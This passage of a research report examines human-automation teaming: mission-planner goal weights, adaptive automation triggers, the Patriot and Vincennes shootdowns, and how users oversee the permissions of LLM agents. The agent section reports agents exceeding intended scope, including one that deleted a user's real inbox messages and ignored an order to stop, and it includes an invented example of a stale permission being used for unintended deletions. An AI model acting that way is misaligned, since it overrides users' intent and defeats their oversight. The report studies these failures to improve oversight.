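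In some versions, participants could use sliders to weight five factors. The instructions stressed two of these, target value and mission time. The other three were risk, distance and the share of available missiles used. Fixed weights produced the best plans on the two stressed factors, but participants gave their highest rating to the version that gave them the most control. They found the sliders intuitive and trusted the resulting plans more.

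If the instructions were a complete statement of the goal, control over the weights led people to make worse plans and like them better. If a real commander would also have cared about risk, as the participants did, the scores may understate how good their plans were. We can't tell which is true from scores that cover only two of the five factors. Thomer (2007), the thesis Clare cites for the study's results, reports that design features intended to build appropriate trust significantly affected trust and, in some cases, the quality of the final plans. It also concludes that operators needed more information about the algorithm to judge how far to trust it. The study had only six participants, so any of these results could easily change in a larger study.

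Bruni and Cummings tried something similar with planners who assigned Tomahawk missiles to targets. According to Clare, the planners could choose and rank the criteria that set the weights. They performed about as well as with a more manual method but needed significantly fewer steps. These planners had more time than an operator whose vehicles are already in the air.

### Changing orders every five minutes

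Clare and colleagues tested adjustable weights during a mission. They recruited 30 students and researchers with an average age of 21, only one of whom had military experience. The participants supervised four vehicles in OPS-USERS, looking for ten hidden targets. Three groups of ten each used a different interface.

One group used the planner's original fixed formula. The other two groups could choose among five goals: covering area, carrying out search tasks the operator had created, tracking targets, destroying hostile targets and saving fuel. The *single-goal* group could select only one at a time, and the *multiple-goal* group could select any combination. A selected goal had a weight of 1.0 and an unselected one 0.05. The researchers offered no values in between, because people who adjust a number from a starting value tend to stay too close to it.

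The exception was the destruction of hostile targets, which had a weight of zero when unselected. Even a weight of 0.05 could have caused trouble, because a low weight makes a goal unimportant but doesn't forbid it. If two plans were otherwise equal and one included an attack, the attack would have added a few hundredths to that plan's score, and the planner would have chosen it whether or not headquarters allowed the attack.

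Each participant flew two 20-minute missions. In one, they had the same orders throughout, to track every target found and destroy every hostile one. In the other, they received new orders every five minutes. The last column of the table shows which goals correspond to each order.

| Minute | Orders | Matching goals |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cover as much area as possible. Tracking is a low priority. Destroy nothing. | Area |
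| 5 | Search the south-east and south-west. Second priority: track known targets. Destroy nothing. | Search tasks, then tracking |
| 10 | Track all targets closely. Second priority: save fuel. Third: destroy hostile targets. | Tracking, then fuel, then destruction |
| 15 | Destroy all hostile targets. | Destruction |

With area coverage selected, the vehicles ignored search tasks created by the operator and stopped actively tracking known targets. An operator who forgot to change the goal and still had area coverage selected after minute five could have created the search tasks that headquarters wanted and seen the vehicles go elsewhere.

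Neither interface let participants enter the ranked orders given at minutes five and ten. The single-goal group had to leave out the lower priorities, and the multiple-goal group had to treat them all as equal. With equal weights of 1.0, plan A in the earlier example scores 1.1 and plan B scores 1.2, so the tracking plan ranks first. A commander who valued coverage twice as much as tracking would prefer plan A by 2.0 to 1.5.

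### What the adjustable planner improved

The three groups did not differ significantly in the area they searched, the targets they found and tracked, or the hostile targets they destroyed, although Clare had predicted that operators with adjustable weights would perform better overall.

The weights may still have mattered, because operators with the fixed formula could follow new orders in other ways, by creating search tasks and modifying the schedules. The overall measures also didn't account for which order was in force. Searching new ground in minute 12 improved the coverage figure, even though the order then was to track targets.

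Operators with the single-goal interface found more targets in the first five minutes of the changing mission than either the fixed-formula group (p = 0.012) or the multiple-goal group (p = 0.02). Clare and colleagues conclude that this interface suits a mission with one goal. But the first change of orders came at minute five, so the result shows that a planner set to one goal serves that goal well, and is little evidence of how operators adapt when the goal changes. A more direct test would be how well operators tracked targets between minutes 10 and 15, when tracking had become the top priority. The researchers measured this, but their paper does not report a difference between the interfaces.

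The clearest benefit was in awareness of the mission. Both adjustable groups were more accurate than the fixed-formula group at reclassifying unknown targets after receiving intelligence about them (p = 0.003 for multiple goals and p = 0.019 for a single goal). The multiple-goal group also answered questions about the mission more accurately than the single-goal group (p = 0.013). The paper also describes the multiple-goal group's advantage over the fixed-formula group on these questions as significant, but the p-value of 0.057 is slightly above the paper's 5% threshold.

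Clare and colleagues suggest that setting goals kept operators more involved in the mission. Choosing goals did not seem to add work, since the groups were equally busy and the multiple-goal group answered two messages faster than the fixed-formula group.

The multiple-goal group also rated its own performance and confidence highest, although its results were no better than the other groups'. Control over a planner may make operators feel more successful than they are, as it may have done in Forest's study. Satisfaction with the plans did not differ between the groups. One member of the multiple-goal group complained that much of the planner's reasoning was hidden and wrote, "I felt like I had to trick it into doing things." Operators could change how much each goal counted, but the planner still did not explain why it left a vehicle idle.

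### Three forbidden attacks

Three operators, all using the single-goal interface, destroyed a hostile target in the first ten minutes of the changing mission, when the orders forbade it. If the interface made no difference, three violators drawn at random from the 30 participants would all fall in the same group about 9% of the time. The pattern is suggestive, but three people are too few to establish that the interface was the cause.

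The interface may have contributed to the violations. The single-goal group changed the planner's goal an average of 28.3 times per mission, compared with 12.4 for the multiple-goal group. Four of its ten members complained in writing about having to choose only one goal. Clare and colleagues think this switching increased the chance of a mistake, but say they can't tell whether the violations came from inexperience, poor training or the design.

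As they describe the system, the armed drone received an attack task only if the operator had selected destruction as the goal, and it could fire only with the operator's approval. If the system worked as intended, each operator who violated the order had two chances to remember it. Neither step reminded them, because the software had no record of the prohibition. The operator kept the right to approve a launch throughout the mission, but whether they were allowed to use it changed at minute ten, and this change appeared only in the orders.

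### Why the comparison is hard to interpret

With ten people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference in performance. The researchers also compared the groups on many measures, which makes it more likely that some of the significant differences arose by chance.

The operators found 11% more targets when the orders changed than when they stayed the same, whichever interface they used. Clare and colleagues point out that the new orders may have helped simply by reminding operators what they were supposed to be doing. The changing mission also began with a specific order to search, while the other mission had a general order to track and destroy. The researchers acknowledge that the direct comparison is somewhat biased because operators with the fixed formula could not change it when their orders changed.

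The groups also differed in more than their ability to change the weights. The adjustable formulas replaced the fixed formula's terms with five quantities that the researchers chose because they related directly to the performance measures. Any advantage could therefore come from a more suitable formula, even if nobody changed it. The researchers leave open whether the participants had simply set better weights than the original designers. A fairer comparison would give every group the same five quantities and let only some groups change the weights during the mission.

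### Looking for conflicts before a system is in use

Designers can also look for conflicting goals before anyone uses a system. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) proposes a method. The analyst draws the person's and the machine's decisions as two connected loops, marks each point where information passes between them, lists what could go wrong there, and traces the causes and effects of each problem.

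Their example is an imaginary AI system that advises air traffic controllers on runway schedules to stop delays from spreading to other flights. An aircraft then asks for an unplanned landing. They based the case on a December 2023 incident in which a busy controller missed a chance to land an aircraft earlier after it declared a fuel emergency.

The example shows how easily an analysis can miss a change of goal. The failures that Larwood and colleagues list for the landing advice include a recommended sequence that keeps changing and one that takes too long to understand. A stable, clear recommendation could still be wrong, because the schedule with the least delay may not land a low-fuel aircraft soonest. Their method includes a question that could reveal this problem, which is whether the person is using the system's output as the designer intended. A controller who uses a delay-reducing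 scheduler in an emergency may not be. The paper illustrates the method but does not test whether analysts who use it find more failures.

### When the system's objective moves

In the cases so far, the person's goal changed while the system's objective stayed fixed. Some researchers expect the reverse problem with AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks in many steps. They expect an agent's objective to change while the person's goal stays the same.

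Lou, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Unraveling Human–AI Teaming* that people often struggle to state their goals, which makes it hard to design AI teammates that share them. Linegang and colleagues proposed a similar idea, implicit goals, 19 years earlier. Lou and colleagues recommend building a shared understanding of tasks and roles through continuous feedback.

A year later, the same researchers questioned whether such an understanding would last. *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming* (Lou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) argues that an agent's priorities can change from one session to the next. A developer may update the model, rewrite its instructions or give it new tools. The agent's memory of earlier sessions may also change which information it retrieves and prioritizes. A person's correction to their mental model of the agent may then no longer apply, which the researchers call *corrective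 obsolescence*. They call it *oversight decoupling* when a person and an agent seem to agree about a task, but the person has lost track of how the agent makes its decisions.

The two-plan example shows that this is at least possible. If the weight on coverage slowly falls from 1.0 to 0.05 while the weight on tracking rises by the same amount, the operator keeps seeing plan A recommended until the coverage weight drops below about 0.57. The recommendation then suddenly changes to plan B. Lou and colleagues describe this pattern in general terms, with differences that build up unnoticed and then appear abruptly.

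These claims are theoretical. The 2025 paper is a review with a research agenda, and the 2026 paper is a self-described commentary. The commentary's abstract uses the word "find" for its main conclusions, but they come from argument and other people's studies. Neither paper reports a new experiment on objectives that shift during work, and neither does the air traffic paper by Larwood and colleagues. The nearest experimental evidence in this report is Bansal and colleagues' finding that people did worse after an incompatible update. In that game, the update changed which errors the adviser made, but not what counted as a good decision.

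The word "objective" is also less exact for agents built on language models. The OPS-USERS planner has a formula that anyone with access to the software can read. These agents usually have no comparable formula, so an observer has to infer an agent's objective from its behaviour. If the agent behaves differently, its priorities may have changed, but it may also have received different information or made a mistake. Saying that its objective "evolved" explains little without separate evidence of the change, such as a record of new instructions.

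Researchers could run a cleaner test with a planner whose weights are known, by changing the weights during a mission without telling the operators and recording when the operators noticed. In the example, plan A's score would fall from 0.91 to about 0.61 before the recommendation changed. The OPS-USERS screen plots such scores, so operators who watched the graph might notice the shift while the recommended plan still showed no sign of it.

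## How moving tasks between person and machine strains understanding

The designers of OPS-USERS divided the tasks in advance, so its operator has to learn this fixed allocation only once. Other systems move tasks between person and machine during the work. Their operators can have the right orders and know what the machine can do, but still not know who is doing what at a given moment.

The National Academies committee calls automation *adaptable* if the operator changes how much the machine does, and *adaptive* if the system makes the change. A pilot who gives the computer a search task when the cockpit gets busy is using adaptable automation. If the computer takes over the search because it has measured the pilot's workload, the automation is adaptive.

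Both approaches respond to a weakness of extensive fixed automation that researchers call the lumberjack effect. More automation improves results while it works, but people come to depend on it and may do worse when it fails. Occasionally returning the task to operators should keep them in practice. The committee cites experiments in which alternating between manual and automatic control reduced workload, kept operators more engaged during the manual periods and helped them retain their skills.

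### What sets off a change

An adaptive system needs a trigger to change its behaviour. Feigh, Dorneich and Hayes (2012) classify such systems by what they can change and by how they detect that a change is due. The simplest trigger is a clock, which returns the task to the operator at set intervals whatever is happening.

Other systems respond to critical events. The US Air Force has fitted fighters with an Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which takes over the controls when it detects that the aircraft is about to hit the ground. According to the National Academies committee, the system has saved several lives but may make pilots more complacent. An event trigger is relatively easy to learn because it depends on a condition outside the operator, and it also works when the pilot is unconscious.

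A performance trigger moves the task to the machine when the operator's results get worse. It responds to the problem the designers care about, but only after the problem has begun. The operator may already have noticed a mistake and be correcting it when the machine takes over.

Physiological triggers are meant to transfer tasks earlier, using brain activity, heart rate or eye movements as signs of overload or fatigue. Midwood (2026), in *A pilot-wellness-informed ecological framework for human-autonomy teaming in future fighter aviation*, warns that these signals are indirect, since each can reflect several processes in the body. As with alarms for rare faults, most overload reports could be false even if the sensor is fairly good. If a pilot is overloaded in 5% of minutes, and the sensor detects 90% of those but wrongly reports overload in 10% of the rest, about two-thirds of the transfers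 would take a task from a pilot who was coping.

The system also has to move the task in the right direction, whether to the person or to the machine. *Adaptive automation*, a paper on distracted driving, describes two possible rules. If the driver is overloaded, the car takes over some of the driving. If the driver is inattentive while the car is driving, the car hands back some or all of it. The second rule should get the driver's attention, but it returns driving to someone the system has just assessed as unready for it.

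### What the operator has to do after a transfer

Operators first have to notice that a task has moved. When they make the change themselves, they know something has changed, though they can still be wrong about what. The pilot of flight 214 knew he had pulled the thrust levers back, but he didn't realize that this had left him in charge of the airspeed.

When tasks move between person and machine, the operator must work out which parts of the job have moved. A car that stops steering may still control its speed. If it hands back both tasks and the driver notices only the steering, neither the driver nor the car is controlling the speed.

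Finally, an operator who takes over a task has to catch up on it. Bainbridge's plant operators came in early to do this. An operator who has been supervising may have followed some of what happened, but automation is often meant to let people do something else, so they may well not have been watching.

These steps take time, and the takeover succeeds only if

n + w + a + r ≤ T,

where n is the time to notice the change, w the time to work out what has moved, a the time to catch up on the task, r the time to respond, and T the time available. Suppose the unmanned boat's sensor fails and the boat returns the steering to its operator 20 seconds before a collision. The operator takes 4 seconds to notice, 3 to realise that they are steering and 10 to find the other vessel, and the boat needs 5 seconds to turn. That makes 22 seconds, so the boats collide. An alarm that cut the first step to 1 second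 would prevent this collision. It would not be enough if the operator needed 15 seconds to find the other vessel.

Transfers also take attention. Suppose a task occupies the operator for 20 seconds of every minute, and handing it over and taking it back each take 15 seconds. The machine then has to keep the task for more than 90 seconds before the operator saves any time. A sensitive trigger that moved the task back and forth every minute would increase the operator's workload.

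### Who should make the change

The main argument for adaptable automation is that operators who choose when to hand over a task can prepare for the handover. The National Academies committee also associates adaptable automation with higher trust, better awareness and greater acceptance. But choosing adds to operators' work, and they may be too busy to do it when they most need help. They may also misjudge how much help they need. *EEG-based performance-driven adaptive automated hazard alerting system in security surveillance support* (2022) cites research showing that people tend to be overconfident and inaccurate when they estimate their own performance and workload.

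So far the evidence slightly favours letting operators decide when tasks move between person and machine (adaptable automation) over letting the system decide (adaptive automation). The committee reports that Calhoun's 2021 review found that adaptable automation generally did better on workload, task performance and operators' preferences. Calhoun also noted that few studies had compared the two.

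In an experiment by Sauer and others, 36 people trained for three hours on a simulated process plant and then ran it for four hours, partly in loud noise. Some changed the level of automation themselves. For others, the system changed it after particular events or when their performance fell. Johnson (2025), in *Teaming With Technology*, reports that no method led to clearly better performance. People who made the changes themselves managed the system more actively under stress and felt more confident. Across this experiment and a related one, changing the level when performance fell sometimes increased workload, fatigue and anxiety. Operators may well feel reprimanded when the system takes over a task after they make a mistake.

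The benefit of a trigger may also depend little on its timing. In *Adaptive Automation for Multiple Aerial Vehicle Supervisory Control*, Ruff, Calhoun and colleagues (2013) suspected that any change in the level of automation might refresh the operator's attention. The level changed with the operator's performance in one group and after a set time in the other. Performance did not differ significantly between the groups, although the performance trigger produced significantly more changes. If the groups did perform equally well, the additional changes may have achieved nothing, or their effect and that of the different trigger could have cancelled out. The researchers recommended a follow-up that pairs participants, so that one receives changes at moments set by the other's performance.

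Heavy workload and poor awareness may also need different remedies. The National Academies committee describes a 2004 experiment in which Kaber and Endsley varied how much of a task the automation did and how much of the time it was on. The amount of the task it did mainly affected operators' awareness of the situation, while the share of time it was on mainly affected their workload. A trigger that only switches the automation on for longer could therefore reduce an operator's workload without helping them understand what is going on.

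*A Neuroergonomics Approach to Mental Workload, Engagement and Human Performance* reports studies in which air traffic controllers performed better with automation triggered by their brain signals than in the other conditions. This suggests that the assistance helped. To show that the brain signals triggered it at good moments, researchers would also have to test a condition in which controllers could request the same assistance themselves.

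### What recent reviews add

Recent reviews contain more recommendations than comparisons. Vogl, D'Alessandro and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Adaptive Automation in Aviation*, searched for aviation research from 2014 to 2023 and found 2,555 records. After they removed duplicates and irrelevant papers, 133 remained, and only 13 of these applied adaptive automation. Most of the other 120 were reviews, design specifications or philosophical papers that mentioned it as a possibility. The 13 systems were too different to compare directly, so Vogl and colleagues relied on their own judgement to derive ten guidelines from them, one of which is to make sure that pilots can always intervene by hand.

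Kargarnovin, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *From testbeds to high-stakes work*, reviewed 104 studies of people working with AI. They conclude that such teams work best when users can, among other things, adjust how much they delegate in different phases of a task. This only weakly supports adaptable automation. The studies' methods varied too much for the reviewers to formally assess their quality, and only six have autonomy as their sole listed topic.

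Unlike the other reviews, Johnson gives a pooled estimate, based on 35 experiments. The estimated reduction in workload is about half a standard deviation, which would be a substantial benefit, but there are good reasons not to rely on it. The paper counts both changes made by the operator and changes made by the system as "adaptive", so the estimate can't show which is better. It also discusses results by Park and by Wang that are missing from its reference list, which makes them hard to check. On recovery from failure, Johnson notes that laboratory studies seldom measured safety directly and often used substitutes such as awareness scores.

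Researchers still can't say with much confidence how a task should be transferred between person and machine. In September 2026, Midwood proposed, as a hypothesis to test, that gradual, reversible transfers would make teams more resilient than sudden, complete ones, except when there is no time for a gradual transfer.

### When the machine acts and a person answers for it

Moving a task to a machine gives the machine authority to act, but responsibility usually stays with a person, because a machine can't face an inquiry or be demoted. The result is an *authority-responsibility mismatch*.

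Even when the division of tasks is fixed, a person can be responsible for the result of a task that the machine controls, but people can discuss this mismatch in advance. When tasks move during work, a switch can transfer authority over a task instantly while job descriptions stay the same. With adaptive automation, the system can make the transfer itself, so the person responsible for the result may not have chosen to hand over the task.

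It can be fair to hold the person responsible, as with a captain who chooses to switch on an autopilot in a crowded harbour. But this assumes that the captain knew what the autopilot would then control and had a real chance to stop it. Otherwise, the captain is answering for something they could not control.

Midwood would leave authority with the pilot except in emergencies that the pilot's organisation has approved beforehand. A system that suddenly takes control because it infers that the pilot is overloaded may surprise the pilot and lose their trust. A system that always waits for confirmation is of little use if the pilot has passed out. Advance approval would make clear that whoever approved the exception shares the responsibility, though it would not remove the mismatch.

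US military policy requires "positive human control" of automated weapons. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) writes that nobody has clearly defined the term and that in practice it can mean little more than "a warm body at the system's control station". Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked on the Patriot air defence system since the late 1970s. The Patriot's record in the 2003 invasion of Iraq shows that the person responsible for an automated weapon may have little control over it.

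### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is a ground-based system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and launches missiles to intercept them. In its semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises it, while in its automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

The logic of Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system of the early 1970s for defending against nuclear missiles. Safeguard was meant for use at the edge of space, in a war so destructive that commanders would accept a high risk of error. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft fly and radar tracks are harder to identify. The Army therefore told crews not to use the automatic mode when it first deployed Patriot in 1984.

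The Army later upgraded Patriot to intercept short-range ballistic missiles, which arrive too fast for an operator to manage each step. Crews used the automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War. Hawley says the Army came out of the war overconfident. It kept using the automatic mode while reducing its crews' training and experience. By 2002, according to Kahn and colleagues, official guidance made automatic engagement the default.

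In 2003, the Patriot air defence system shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three people. The system had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The rules allowed crews to fire at such a missile in self-defence.

After the Tornado's loss, commanders wanted another check before the system fired. They had Patriot units put their launchers on standby but left the system in automatic mode. This changed which decisions the crew made.

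| Mode and launchers | What leads to firing | How people can prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-automatic, launchers ready | An operator authorises the engagement | Withhold authorisation |
| Automatic, launchers ready | The system identifies a target | Stop the engagement in time |
| Automatic, launchers on standby | The system identifies a target and someone makes a launcher ready | Leave the launchers on standby, or stop the engagement in time |

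In all three cases, an operator could also abort the missile in flight.

Radar interference then produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. The tactical director, the officer supervising the engagement from battalion headquarters, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the director only meant to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The director either did not know this would happen or had forgotten it under pressure. There was no ballistic missile for the interceptor to find, and its seeker detected the F-18 instead.

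The standby arrangement had given people back the decision to fire, but it tied that decision to a control they also used to get ready. With the launchers on standby, nobody could prepare to fire without firing. This form of mode confusion arose because commanders had changed the division of tasks between people and the machine to make the system safer.

An Army board of inquiry recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not stopping the engagement after launch, saying there had been enough evidence to do so. Hawley considers this hindsight bias. He thinks the crews did what the Army had trained them to do, and he doubts that the launch crew knew they were firing at an aircraft. The two conditions for fair responsibility at least partly support his view. The director apparently did not realise what the order would do, and had very little time to find out once the missile was in the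 air. However, the director did have a way to stop it, and how usable that was depends on what the screens showed in those seconds.

It is less clear who decided to fire at the Tornado. Hawley attributes both shootdowns to the Army's use of the automatic mode. Kahn and colleagues write that in some of the incidents Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the engagement. Hawley says specifically that the F-18 batteries were in automatic mode, so if both accounts are right, the Tornado is more likely to be the engagement a person confirmed. That person would have approved the system's mistake despite having the authority to refuse. Hawley writes elsewhere that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated.

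Later reviews blamed the system and the training as well as the crews. Kahn and colleagues report that the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found in 2005 that a series of human and machine failures had combined. It judged Patriot's operating philosophy, protocols, displays and software unsuited to the mission. The Army's board criticised training that emphasised "rote drills" over judgement.

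The Air Force, which controlled Patriot operations, responded to the second shootdown by forbidding Patriot units to fire without its specific approval, even in self-defence. The order brought authority and responsibility together, but ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for anyone to ask permission. Hawley says it effectively took Patriot out of the war. The Army later added more oversight of engagement decisions and taught crews to question the system's identifications. But Hawley wrote in 2017 that training was not substantially longer, and that similar incidents still occurred in tests when events did not follow the script.

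Hawley's account is partly personal, and he has an interest in being right. He warned the Army in 1992 about using the automatic mode this way. He recalls that a specialist on the investigating team told him his old paper had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in the war. But the warning predates the shootdowns, which makes it better evidence than an explanation produced afterwards.

### Did the Navy divide decisions better?

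Kahn and colleagues compare the Army's Patriot with Aegis, the system that US Navy ships use to track and shoot down aircraft and missiles. Both can fire without human input, but a person can stop them. They argue that the Army biased its operators towards the system, while the Navy favoured human decisions. On an Aegis ship, several qualified sailors help to identify a radar track, and they can do so by hand even when the system is in an autonomous mode. A 1991 Navy training manual warns that equipment for recognising friendly aircraft may malfunction.

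In 1988, during the Iran-Iraq war, the Aegis ship USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian vessels when its crew mistook Iran Air Flight 655 for an Iranian fighter and shot it down, killing nearly 300 people. Kahn and colleagues report that Aegis had correctly identified the plane as a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew reported it as a descending military one.

Kahn and colleagues conclude from the Patriot and Aegis cases that an organisation's policies significantly affect how far its operators over-rely on automation. That is plausible, but the comparison is weak evidence for it, because the services also differed in their crews, missions and systems. Kahn and colleagues write that Aegis crews can switch on separate rules for querying aircraft, identifying them and removing false tracks, and can limit the queries to a particular area. Hawley describes Patriot's automatic mode as mostly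 all or nothing. If Navy crews kept more control, the design of Aegis may have helped.

The dates of these documents also limit their use as evidence. The Army's guidance on automatic engagement came out the year before the Patriot shootdowns, so it may have influenced them. The Navy's manual came out three years after the Vincennes incident, so it can't show what that crew had learned, and the Navy might even have added the warnings because of the incident.

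Two shootdowns on one side and one on the other also don't show which approach is safer. Comparing the rates would require knowing how many aircraft each service's crews tracked in combat, how often they came close to firing, and how many real threats they stopped.

It is also uncertain whether the Vincennes crew was biased against the automation, as Kahn and colleagues suggest. Distrusting a correct display is different from misreading it or failing to look at it. The crew was under attack and had received intelligence warnings of an assault that weekend, so they may have seen what they expected to see. If so, the Navy's policy left the decision to people but did not cause their mistake.

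Even without a comparison between services, the F-18 case supports the narrower claim that automatic mode took the final decision to fire away from an operator. The order to ready the launchers allowed the system to fire, whereas with the batteries in semi-automatic mode, an operator would still have had to decide. That operator might still have approved the launch, since the false track looked like a ballistic missile. The Vincennes crew fired even though they had full authority over the decision and their system had identified the aircraft correctly.

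## How users understand the authority of AI agents

Patriot could do only a few things, and its designers had decided in advance which of them it could do in each mode. An AI agent built on a large language model isn't limited to a short list of actions like this. Its operator, whom researchers usually call the user, states a goal in ordinary language, and the agent works out the steps.

An AI agent works in a loop. The model reads the request and produces a call to a *tool*, an operation that another program offers, such as reading an email or deleting a file. The surrounding software runs the call and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. This repeats until the model produces a final answer. Yan (2026) explains in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* that agents can discover new tools as they work, and that no central authority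 checks whether a tool's description covers everything it does.

Three things mainly set an agent's authority boundary, the line between what it may do alone and what needs a person's decision. With a *permission request*, the agent pauses before an action so the user can allow or deny it. A *standing permission* allows a class of actions in advance, such as editing any file in one folder. A *written instruction* tells the model in ordinary language what to do or avoid. Some products also use a second model to review actions and decide which need the user's approval.

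Software that sits between the model and its tools can enforce permission requests and standing permissions because it can hold back a tool call. A written instruction is only more text that the model reads and may not follow. Yan cites an AI safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox and kept going after an order to stop.

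### Able, permitted and intended

An agent's technical abilities, its permissions and what the user meant it to do can all differ. Suppose a user asks a coding agent to repair one project's login page. The user lets it edit anything in a workspace that holds several projects, but doesn't let it install programs.

| Action | Able? | Permitted? | Intended? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit the login page | Yes | Yes | Yes |
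| Rewrite part of another project in the workspace | Yes | Yes | No |
| Install a program that the repair requires | Yes | No | Yes |
| Try out the page on the user's phone | No, it has no tool for this | Yes | Yes |

The second row is close to a real case. A software practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, but it changed others as well. Another interviewee found that an agent with full permission created extra files and edited the project's README. Neither agent exceeded its permissions, so a check that only compared each action with a list of permitted ones would not have flagged either case. Some newer permission systems also take the user's instructions into account, but the interviewees still ran into the problem.

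### What practitioners see before they approve

Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners between June and August 2026, then surveyed 115 others to see how common the patterns from the interviews were. They asked 107 of the survey respondents about permissions, excluding those who had never noticed an agent asking for permission.

Practitioners understand agents mainly through what they can inspect. In the survey, 73.9% reviewed the agent's changes by hand, 67.0% checked its logs or the reasoning it displayed, and 39.1% used another tool or agent to check its work. Interviewees were less sure how an agent decides what to do, when it asks for permission and where their data goes. Some agents start sub-agents to work on parts of a task, and one interviewee said that you can't really perceive what these sub-agents are doing. Another approved an action and then watched the agent do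 something different from what they had expected.

Almost half of the interviewees described their understanding of how agents behave as partial or absent, whereas 73.0% of survey respondents said they understood it fully. But 62.6% of respondents also doubted whether agents did what they claimed to be doing, so at least a third must have reported both full understanding and doubt. Perhaps they meant that they understood the agents' output, which is the part they can check.

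With only a partial view, practitioners judge a request by its scope and risk.

| Request or situation | Response | Share of 107 |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only access | More willing to grant | 98.1% |
| The agent works in an isolated environment | More willing to grant | 82.2% |
| Access has clear bounds | More willing to grant | 81.3% |
| Deleting files | Less willing to grant | 69.2% |
| The request does not fit the task | Less willing to grant | 67.3% |
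| Access to sensitive data | Would never grant | 61.7% |
| Full administrator rights | Would never grant | 56.1% |

These rules are sensible, but applying them takes attention. Only 47.7% of respondents said they read permission requests carefully, while 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained of having to click something every 10 seconds, which defeated the purpose of using an agent to work faster.

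Salerno and colleagues also cite a 93% approval rate for permission requests from the coding agent Claude Code. Most of these requests may be harmless, so the rate does not prove that users are careless. But, as with alarms for rare faults, if one request in 50 goes beyond the task, a user who approves everything will usually be right and will get little practice at spotting the exception. Salerno and colleagues therefore warn designers against treating repeated approvals as a sign of what the user wants.

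The study relies on volunteers' self-reports rather than observation of how they handled requests. The volunteers may have overstated how careful they are, since 70.1% said they pay close attention to permissions but far fewer said they read the requests carefully.

### Approving actions that nobody asked for

Yan observed how people responded to requests. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in the software industry, supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven actions were necessary for the assigned tasks, and the other seven were *overreach*, meaning that they went beyond those tasks. For example, the assistant tried to buy a $25 airport lounge pass, read private messages and post publicly that the user was travelling.

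One group approved or denied every action. In a second group, a model reviewed the actions first, let eight through and sent the other ten, including all seven cases of overreach, to the participant. Participants in a third group wrote their own rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and accessing private information. Actions outside these categories ran automatically.

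| | User decides on every action | Review by a model | User's own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average number of requests | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach requests approved | 96 of 238 (40%) | 142 of 308 (46%) | 133 of 199 (67%) |
| Share of all overreach that ran | 40% | 46% | 60% |

Participants in the three groups approved 371 of 745 overreach requests, or about half. Those who had written their own rules let the most overreach through, even though such rules are meant to set limits before the agent acts. After statistical adjustment, their blocking rate was 20.1 percentage points lower than that of the group that decided on every action. It was also 14.5 points lower than the model-review group's, but that difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

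Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10, so they still had to make most decisions themselves during the day. Of the 148 cases of overreach that ran in this group, participants explicitly approved 133, and the other 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

The 67% approval rate partly reflects who saw the requests. Participants who had ruled out access to private information never received requests for it, so more permissive participants answered those requests. But this can't explain the whole gap, because 60% of overreaching actions ran even when the automatic blocks are counted. Another possible problem is that 19 of the 35 rule-writers joined in a later round without random assignment. They did not create the gap, because without them the difference from the group that decided on every action was still 25.0 points. Rule-writers may have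 approved more because they assumed that anything that got past their rules was probably acceptable, but the study did not test this.

These approvals were not necessarily mistakes, because overreach here means only that the assigned task did not call for the action. About 90% of participants who saw a request to call the airport and confirm the flight approved it, and a real traveller might welcome the call. Permission requests are meant to let users extend the agent's authority, and users do so by approving them.

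Other approvals are harder to defend because they contradicted what participants had said before the simulated day about how an assistant should handle the same actions. In 56 cases, a rule-writer who had answered "never" for an action later received a request for it, because the rule for its category was "ask". Rule-writers approved 24 of these requests. No real money or messages were at stake, so participants may have been more relaxed than they would be with their own accounts.

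All three groups reported a strong sense of control, but that feeling was a poor guide to the results, as it was with the adjustable mission planners.

### An approval that outlasts its goal

A user can also grant a permission for good reasons and then change the goal. Suppose a journalist has transcribed the 30 recorded interviews on her laptop and asks an agent to delete the recordings to free up space. The agent requests permission to delete files in the Interviews folder, and she grants it for the whole session.

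After 12 deletions, her editor asks for a podcast. She types, "Change of plan. Prepare the remaining recordings for a podcast, and keep the folder under 2 gigabytes." The agent makes a compressed copy of each remaining recording and deletes the 18 originals to stay under the limit.

| Deleting an original recording | Able? | Permitted? | Intended? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change of plan | Yes | Yes | Yes |
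| After the change of plan | Yes | Yes | No |

The user sees no request because her approval specifies an action and a folder but not a purpose. This example is invented, and it assumes only that an approval can last for a session and that a new goal does not cancel it. Salerno and colleagues report that two coding agents, Copilot CLI and Codex, distinguish one-off approvals from permissions that last for a session or longer.

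The mission planners with outdated weights kept pursuing the old goal after the orders changed, whereas this agent pursues the new goal with authority that the journalist granted for the old one. She may remember the approval, but she gave it when she wanted the recordings deleted. It now lets the agent delete anything in the folder that interferes with making a podcast.

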